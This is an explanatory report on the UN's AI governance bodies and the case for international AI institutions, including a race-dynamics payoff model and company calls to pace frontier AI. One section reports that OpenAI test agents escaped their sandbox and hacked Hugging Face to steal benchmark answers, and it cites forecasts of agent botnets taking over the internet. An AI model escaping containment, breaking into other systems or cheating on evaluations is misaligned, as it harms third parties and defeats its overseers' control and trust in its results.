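# A UN advisory body on artificial intelligence and the prospects for global AI governance

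## Where did the calls for a UN advisory body on AI come from?

In October 2023, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), a group of 39 experts, to advise on how countries should govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. It finished its work after about a year with seven recommendations, two of which led to standing UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments and others, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules, inspect data centres or give orders to companies.

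Several of the people who called for a global AI body wanted something stronger than an advisory body. Since 2018 the proposals have ranged from a panel that summarises research, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes civilian nuclear technology. A global body could also be set up outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries agreed to found a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The UN's own output so far is modest, partly because of how the UN works.

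### What the UN can and cannot do

The UN has no legislature. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations that governments can legally ignore. The Assembly does control the UN's own budget and organisation, so it can set up a new panel or forum inside the UN by resolution, but it cannot give that body the right to enter laboratories.

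The Security Council can bind states because all UN members have agreed under the Charter to carry out its decisions. Where it finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Substantive decisions need nine votes from its 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, can therefore each block any binding decision on AI.

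In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and added that "only member states can create it", Global News reported. The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and may convene advisers or make proposals, but he cannot found such an agency. The IAEA has its own treaty, which is the usual way to create lasting obligations for states, though a treaty binds only those that formally consent to it. Expert bodies give advice, and their influence depends on what governments do with it.

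### The Canadian and French panel

Canada and France, acting outside the UN, made an early call for an international study group on AI in June 2018, shortly before a summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a body of government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent staff. The group would work independently, analyse the scientific and economic evidence, and become a global point of reference.

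By December 2018 the study group had a name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and a proposed mandate. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, it would write reports and assessments "at the request of its members". This was close to the work of the IPCC, in which experts assess research and governments decide what to do about it. But the Canadian and French panel was also to guide "responsible adoption" of AI. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) states that participants would have to commit to protecting human rights and "democratic values, processes and institutions". Countries join the IPCC without any such pledge. This condition made it easier for like-minded states to agree and made it unlikely that China would join.

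Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest by May 2019. When the body started work in 2020, it had become the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, founded by 14 countries and the European Union. The founders included the United States, which was not on the 2019 list, but not China or any country in Africa or South America. Their stated aim, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", which is quite different from a global assessment of the evidence. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the partnership's working group on responsible AI and became co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel six years later.

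### The UN's digital roadmap

Guterres had convened a UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018. Its 20 members, led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, covered many topics besides AI, including internet access and cybersecurity. They reported in June 2019. Their best-known statement on AI, which concerned weapons, was that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

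Guterres responded the following year with a roadmap (United Nations, 2020). He named three weaknesses in existing efforts on AI: developing countries were largely absent from the main forums, there was no common platform to bring together the more than 160 existing sets of AI principles, and public officials often lacked the expertise to oversee the technology. To address these, he said he intended to set up a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation. In UN usage, "multi-stakeholder" means that companies, academics and civil society groups sit alongside governments.

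The plan for the Advisory Body came more than two years before the public excitement about chatbots, but it then stalled for three years. The body was originally meant to remedy poor coordination and unequal access. The roadmap has passages on autonomous weapons and faked video, but nothing on AI that its makers might fail to control.

### The calls of 2023

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. In May 2023 three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than human experts, and they thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

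They proposed that the leading developers coordinate their work. Governments could merge the main efforts into one project, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier AI capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. They also expected the world to eventually need "something like an IAEA", an international authority over any effort above a set threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy their systems. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find projects above the threshold.

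The proposal covered only systems well beyond those of 2023, and Altman and his co-authors wanted companies and open-source projects below that threshold to stay free of licences and audits. The agency was to deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and national governments would follow. A developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) was asking for inspection of its own industry, but only later and above a threshold that nobody had yet defined. The text supports reading this either as candour about the danger or as a way to keep regulators off current products.

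On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI, called by the United Kingdom. In his *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern. Powerful models were already in the hands of the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical agents, could move around the world leaving very little trace. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

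Guterres nevertheless welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity "to support collective efforts to govern this extraordinary technology". As models he offered the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the IPCC. The IAEA inspects, ICAO agrees safety standards that national authorities then apply, and the IPCC assesses research, so a government could support the new entity without saying which of the three it had in mind. In the same speech, he announced a smaller step that he could take on his own authority, a group of advisers who would report on the options by the end of the year.

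### How the Advisory Body worked

Guterres chose the 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from nominations by governments and a public call for candidates. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations, while a draft timeline from the Advisory Body lists 1,800 or more nominees from 128 countries. The co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish government official. Members served in a personal capacity, so they could not make commitments for a government or an employer.

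The members' terms of reference allowed the second of their two reports to include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. But the members also had to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of national governments and industry, and to avoid duplicating other forums.

The interim report appeared in December 2023, less than two months after the body started work. The members set out five guiding principles in it. AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, and develop together with data governance. It should also work through a universal network of many kinds of participants and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The members also argued for settling which functions the world needed before asking which existing organisation to copy. Global Partners Digital noted in *The Final Report of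 HLAB-AI* (2024) that the members kept the principles unchanged in their final report.

In the first half of 2024, members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence held 18 themed sessions with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and met in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The body published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) on 19 September. It presented the text as a majority consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

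The members' diagnosis was close to that of the 2020 roadmap. They found gaps in representation (118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN), in coordination, and in turning commitments into practice. They based their recommendations on these gaps.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body proposed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Independent experts who issue an annual report, quarterly digests and special reports on new risks | The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025, with one summary report a year and thematic briefs as needed |
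| 2. Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year for governments and others, including voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents | The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025; it meets once a year |
| 3. Standards exchange | A register of definitions and technical standards for measuring AI systems, and a place to debate them and find gaps | Absent from the 2025 resolution |
| 4. Capacity development network | Linked training centres that also offer compute and data to researchers and officials | Absent from the 2025 resolution, which points to existing UN programmes instead |
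| 5. Global fund | Money and donated resources for countries that cannot afford compute, data or training | Guterres sent the General Assembly a report on voluntary financing in July 2025; the August resolution contains no fund |
| 6. Data framework | Shared definitions, standards on the origin of training data, and model contracts for exchanging it | Absent from the 2025 resolution, apart from open data as a topic for the Global Dialogue |
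| 7. AI office | A small office under the Secretary-General to support all the rest | The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does part of the work, jointly with other UN offices |

The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies grew out of the office of the UN's technology envoy and covers digital policy in general. It shares the secretariat for the Global Dialogue with Guterres's executive office, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecommunications agency) and UNESCO (its agency for education, science and culture) (United Nations, 2026). The Advisory Body had wanted one office to handle coordination, which these four now share.

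The fund has progressed slowly. Governments had asked Guterres for financing options, and he reported on ways to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", a phrase quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025). All the options depend on voluntary contributions. Governments most fully took up the recommendations for a panel and a yearly meeting, which required the least of them because neither needs large sums or common rules on data.

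### Why there was no agency

The Advisory Body gave two reasons for not recommending an international AI agency. First, its consultations had persuaded it that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification (checking that parties keep an agreement) and enforcement. Second, member states showed little appetite for an expensive new organisation, and the body's members wanted proposals that governments could carry out within about a year. They did not say whether they would have recommended an agency if member states had been more willing.

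They also doubted the nuclear comparison. Under the IAEA's central bargain, countries receive help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they won't make weapons. This works because nuclear technology involves specific materials and well-defined processes, many of them controlled by states, and because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. Weaponised AI, the members wrote, "promises to be neither". ICAO was also a poor model, because regulators can tell a civilian airliner from a military aircraft far more easily than they can separate the civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI system.

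They left the question open, however, and the Advisory Body listed developments that might justify starting a formal process. One was the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. Another was the deployment of systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state. A third was signs of superintelligence, which the members did not see in the systems of 2024. A future agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations.

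The members acknowledged that AI develops quickly and is hard to inspect, so a government that waits for a threat to appear may respond too late. They proposed a "watching brief", under which the scientific panel would commission research on the question for its quarterly digests and the policy dialogue would become a place to share information about serious incidents. The decision against an agency therefore depends on the two bodies they did recommend. Without that monitoring, it is hard to see how governments would learn in time that the conditions had changed.

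### From the Compact to the two UN bodies

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body's final report came out, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a statement of shared aims on digital technology. The Compact is an annex to a larger declaration, the Pact for the Future, and neither is a treaty. In the passage reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, governments undertook to establish a scientific panel on AI within the UN and to start a global dialogue. Governments had been negotiating the Compact for months, so three days was too short for the final report to change it, and any influence the Advisory Body had must have come through its interim report and earlier briefings to member states.

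The Pact was adopted by consensus, but Russia, with Iran, North Korea, Syria and others, had proposed a late amendment on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty, which would also have played down the role of civil society and business, according to the United Nations (2024). A motion against considering the amendment passed with 143 votes, and Russia distanced itself from the agreement, as DW reported. The dispute was more about the Pact as a whole than its passages on AI, but it showed how strongly some governments objected to the multi-stakeholder approach behind the Advisory Body's proposals.

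The Compact left open how large the panel would be, who would choose its members and how often the dialogue would meet. Consultations on these points began in January 2025. A first draft followed in March, and by mid-May diplomats had reached a fifth reading, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly settled these points on 26 August 2025, when it adopted without a vote *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created both bodies.

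Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the Scientific Panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. The panel did come from that recommendation, but the idea goes back to the Canadian and French plan of 2018, and negotiators dropped much of what the Advisory Body had recommended. The panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive", and military AI is outside the scope of both the panel and the Global Dialogue. The quarterly digests, which were to carry the research on whether the world needs an agency, were also dropped, and incident-sharing is not among the Dialogue's listed topics. Either body could still take up these tasks, but the resolution does not assign them.

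## Why might AI need international institutions?

The Advisory Body concluded in 2024 that nobody had yet made the case for an AI agency with enforcement powers. The broader case for international institutions, including weak ones, rests on four arguments: AI can do harm across borders, competitors cannot safely slow down alone, governments lack shared evidence about the technology, and most countries have little access to its benefits and no say in rules that affect them. These arguments support different kinds of institution, some of which don't require worldwide membership.

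### Harm across borders

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. They reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI was scoring the agents on a cybersecurity test, and they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

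The break-in did little damage, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expects worse from more capable agents with the same faults. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, but organisations in every country already run much of the same software, so the harm could spread across borders. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that one of the company's models found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within a few weeks. An attacker who found those flaws first could use them in any country where the software runs.

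However, governments have long faced cross-border crime without creating a world agency to regulate computers. Only a few countries are home to frontier AI developers, and good laws there could stop most of the harm at its source. But other governments cannot make those countries pass such laws, and a law can come too late. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, its home government cannot recall the copies. The cross-border argument is therefore a good reason for common safety rules and quick warnings between governments, but a weaker one for a large new organisation.

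### The race as a game

Competition creates another problem, even if every developer wants to be careful. A developer that slows down to work on safety may lose its lead to one that does not. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both sides worse off.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each either pace (limit how fast their AI advances) or race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better for A. B faces the same payoffs.

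| A's choice | A's payoff if B paces | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with no checks | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with checks and penalties | 2 | 1 |

Without checks, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pacing together. A promise to pace does not help, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

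Now suppose that checks and penalties cut a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and only 2 by racing, so A paces too. Mutual pacing is now stable, since neither developer gains by being the only one to race. But mutual racing is still stable, because a developer that paces while the other races gets 0 instead of 1.

The outcome depends on what the two expect of each other. If A thinks that B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pacing is better only if *p* is more than one half. Besides punishing cheats, an agreement therefore has to convince each side that the other will probably comply.

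The checks could work even if they were far from perfect. If a lone racer got 0 when caught and 4 otherwise, a 50% chance of detection would reduce its expected payoff to 2, and any chance above 25% would bring it below the 3 it could get by pacing. A government can provide the checks and penalties for companies in its own country, but companies in different countries have no common government, so a treaty or an international inspectorate could fill that role.

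The model leaves out that there are more than two developers, that they are not equally strong, and that the leader may like an agreement that freezes everyone's position. It also ignores that developers choose repeatedly. If A and B could see each other's moves, and each answered a betrayal by racing from then on, they could sustain pacing without an inspector, provided they valued the next round at least a third as much as the current one. AI may be a poor fit for this repeated game. Anthropic argues that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

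The payoffs are also disputed. Someone who thinks the dangers are small and the benefits of AI urgent may prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing, in which case there is no dilemma. A developer who expected to lose control of its own system by racing would not value a solo lead at 4, and might pace without any agreement. The table also leaves out people who build no frontier AI but live with the result.

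A harder objection is that an agreement might restrain only those who honor it. Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It would therefore make any slowdown conditional on proof that the others have slowed too. Getting that proof depends on inspection methods that nobody has yet tried on frontier AI.

### What the companies have asked for

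In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause. Its AI, Claude, was by then writing more than 80% of the code the company put into use, and Anthropic thought AI systems might come to design their own successors. It wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing.

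Employees of competing companies took up the idea on 28 July 2026 in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduced the full text. The signatories said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

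A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories were still a small minority of the workforce. Mowshowitz quoted a rough count that compared an early version of the list with LinkedIn staff numbers and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's AI company had signed. The statement is good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but it doesn't show what the other employees think.

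By the autumn some company leaders wanted more than preparation. In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said that limiting the speed of progress did not mean halting it. The companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month.

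On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, OpenAI and Anthropic both published new appeals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development. One limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. He still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

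In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limits could not be enforced without these details.

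Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further that day and endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI.

All of these companies have money at stake. Anthropic's call in June came days after it confidentially filed to list its shares, and not long after investors valued it at close to $1 trillion, as Scientific American noted. A Chinese commentary, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), also noted the timing. Warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was asking for a slower race while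 his company was winning it, and doubted that the industry should police itself at all.

The companies have accepted some delays to training. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped again, which it said came "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks. Both delays were short, and a company can accept a short delay more easily than a long one.

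Self-interest doesn't make the race argument wrong. In the game, even a purely selfish developer would rather everyone pace themselves than everyone race, so either a sincere company or a cynical one could have published these appeals. Their response to binding rules that go against their interests is a better test of sincerity, and the record there is mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several US states for mandatory outside audits.

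### Evidence that governments can share

Much of what governments know about frontier AI comes from the companies that build it. OpenAI chose what to publish about its escaped agents, and Anthropic measured its own share of AI-written code. Officials also hear very different accounts of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. President Trump has called talk of such risks a "HOAX" designed to help China.

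The United States has a federal agency that evaluates some companies' models, but most countries have nothing comparable. A shared scientific body with no financial stake in the companies could examine their claims and spare each government the cost of building its own laboratory.

An international panel might make little difference if governments disagree because their interests differ. Two countries can read the same report about a dangerous capability, and one may restrict it while the other tries to acquire it first. The panel can also see only what companies and governments agree to show it. These are good reasons to expect modest results, but shared evidence could also help governments agree to pace AI development, because any such agreement needs a measure that all the parties trust. OpenAI has suggested a measure that it calculates and publishes for its own models, so a rival government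 would want someone else to check the figures.

That checking could start without a treaty. Anthropic has already begun to work with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like employees have. An international body could give countries with no frontier companies, and no power to demand access, a way to learn what such evaluators find.

### Countries without a say

The Advisory Body surveyed seven AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries, about three in five UN members, belonged to none of them. Most of these countries are in the global South. Only seven countries belonged to every initiative: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. That number is small partly because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which only G7 members could join. The 118 figure is more informative, because the survey also included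 broader efforts such as the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England.

Decisions made in one country can also determine who gets to use the technology in others. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its newest models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own after US officials raised concerns about its capabilities. There may have been good security reasons for both decisions, but neither customers in other countries nor their governments had a vote on them.

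Still, giving every country a seat could slow down an urgent agreement. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed "Pacing the Frontier" but thinks a mechanism for slowing AI could begin with just the United States and China, perhaps joined by countries they could easily sway. The two countries made a small start in September, when the White House took steps, which Amodei welcomed, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

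Ball's argument is convincing for a limit on frontier training, because few countries have any to limit. It is much weaker for a country mainly concerned about the price of compute, or about a harm that neither power wants to discuss. The choice of who takes part affects which dangers get attention. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in September that talk of existential risk was pushing aside present dangers such as the use of AI in weapons.

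Membership alone would not give anyone access to AI, though. Each of the 118 countries already has a vote in the General Assembly, and the Advisory Body's proposed fund still has no guaranteed money. Exclusion is a strong reason to consult more countries, but to remedy it, someone would also have to pay for computing power and training.

### The case against global institutions

National law may be able to handle much of AI governance. The United States could impose audits and waiting periods on companies within its borders without any other country's agreement. Several US states have already passed laws on frontier AI, and *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) warns that models beyond their makers' control could endanger essential systems. The laws of large markets can also affect companies elsewhere. The European Union's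 AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based, and a company may find it simpler to follow one strict rule everywhere than to build separate versions.

Rules tied to market access leave a gap because they take effect at the point of sale. They do not cover a system like one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a research prototype that the company never meant to sell. A national law could cover it, but would not bind a competitor abroad. Supporters of national rules can also support international ones. In his August statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employees' request and called for mandatory rules at home.

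Another objection is that early global rules could lock in mistakes, because treaties are slow to amend. Amodei himself thinks that a pause in 2023, when the idea first attracted wide attention, would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. A treaty that set a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could also prove mistaken, since developers can make a model more useful without changing its perplexity, for example by giving it better tools. But waiting is risky too, because earlier systems of arms inspection took decades to build. Preparing the tools now and deciding on limits later, as the July signatories proposed, partly avoids both problems.

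Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while makers of small custom models cannot. A threshold that exempts small developers would address much of this objection, but VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. A global body would also have to decide whether to exempt small developers, and the largest companies would have the most staff to send to its meetings.

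In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. On this view, money and political effort might do more good repairing vulnerable software or preparing hospitals for attacks than negotiating a limit on AI that some developers would evade.

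A country can start building resilience at once, without its rivals' consent, and resilience also helps against dangers that nobody predicted. Poorer countries may need outside help to pay for it, which international institutions could provide by acting more like a development fund than an inspectorate. Resilience can also be compatible with pacing. Altman's reason for slowing down, after the Hugging Face break-in, was to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities. How much slowing that requires depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. If automated research produces dangerous systems faster than hospitals and software companies can prepare, resilience alone will not be enough, but a slower spread of AI through the economy would give national measures more time to work.

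## How do the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI work?

Governments created the Scientific Panel so that they could all draw on the same evidence about AI, and the Global Dialogue so that every country would have a place to discuss it. The General Assembly set out the rules for both in resolution 79/325 of August 2025.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates, and governments can also nominate people. He then draws up a list of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. Government nominees get "due consideration" but no reserved places. Governments still have more control over the Panel's membership than they had over the Advisory Body's, which Guterres chose himself.

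The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. UN staff may not serve on the Panel. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and China can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them. No more than two may share an affiliation, such as an employer. This stops one company or university from dominating the Panel, but it doesn't limit how many members work in the AI industry as a whole.

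Candidates must disclose every conflict of interest, including financial, professional and personal ties that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. However, the resolution doesn't list which conflicts would disqualify someone, assign anyone to judge them, or require the UN to publish what candidates disclose.

The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

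### What the Panel may write

The Panel assesses existing research. It must produce one summary report a year and can add briefs on particular subjects. Members present the report at the Global Dialogue, and the co-chairs can discuss the Panel's work with governments in the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It has no right to demand documents, models or data from a company or a government.

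The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments what researchers know about a problem and what different responses have achieved, but not which response to choose. Suppose some countries make AI developers report serious incidents and others don't. The Panel could compare how many incidents came to light in each group and conclude that compulsory reporting uncovers more of them. It would break the rule if it urged every government to make reporting compulsory.

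Under this rule, governments that disagree about AI can more easily accept the same report, though they can also ignore it without going against anyone's advice. The boundary between evidence and advice is not always clear. One of the Panel's planned briefs covers how well different instruments for governing AI work, and a finding that one of them fails will read like advice against using it. The co-chairs have been cautious so far, declining to make policy recommendations with the first report because, as Tanner and colleagues explain, they thought this would politicise the Panel's evidence.

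The Panel and the Dialogue cover only non-military AI, a restriction that diplomats widened during the negotiations. The June 2025 draft put to the UN General Assembly limited only the resolution itself to non-military AI, so the Panel might have argued that it could still examine military uses in its own reports. The July draft extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

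The exclusion depends on an AI system's purpose, not its type. The Panel can presumably study a model that finds flaws in software, since companies use such models to repair their products, but not an army's use of the same model to attack an enemy's network. Governments discuss military AI elsewhere in the UN. In 2026 the UN adopted a resolution on it for the third year in a row, on a proposal by South Korea and the Netherlands (Korean Culture and Information Service, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*).

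### Staff and money

The Assembly gave the two bodies no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates", which in practice means using staff the UN already employs. He can also draw on a working group on AI, led by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, that brings together more than 60 UN bodies.

For anything beyond that, the Panel and the Dialogue rely on donations. The Assembly encouraged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel to meetings. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that assesses its products. Contributions have to be public, but the resolution doesn't limit their size.

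### The first 40 members and the vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the first Panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Guterres chose 40 and described the group as geographically diverse and gender-balanced. Its members come from all five UN regional groups.

The Assembly took up the list on 12 February 2026. At the same meeting it appointed two members of a UN oversight unit without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the Panel. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and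 Asia supported the list.

The American representative cited sovereignty to explain her country's vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes her as calling the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that she said would determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

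Her objection makes more sense as a worry about the future than as a response to the two bodies' current powers, because a panel that is not even allowed to make recommendations cannot regulate anything. An official assessment can influence the laws that governments later write, so a government that wants few foreign rules for its companies has a reason to object early.

The United States did not ask for a vote on resolution 79/325, though it was willing to vote alone that day. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that it cast the only vote against another text, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. Less than six months later, in February, it objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which left some room for a different panel.

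Ukraine abstained for another reason. It supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person helped run a leading state-owned bank and had close links with Russian institutions. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against one candidate alone, and the disclosure rules included no procedure for challenging a candidate.

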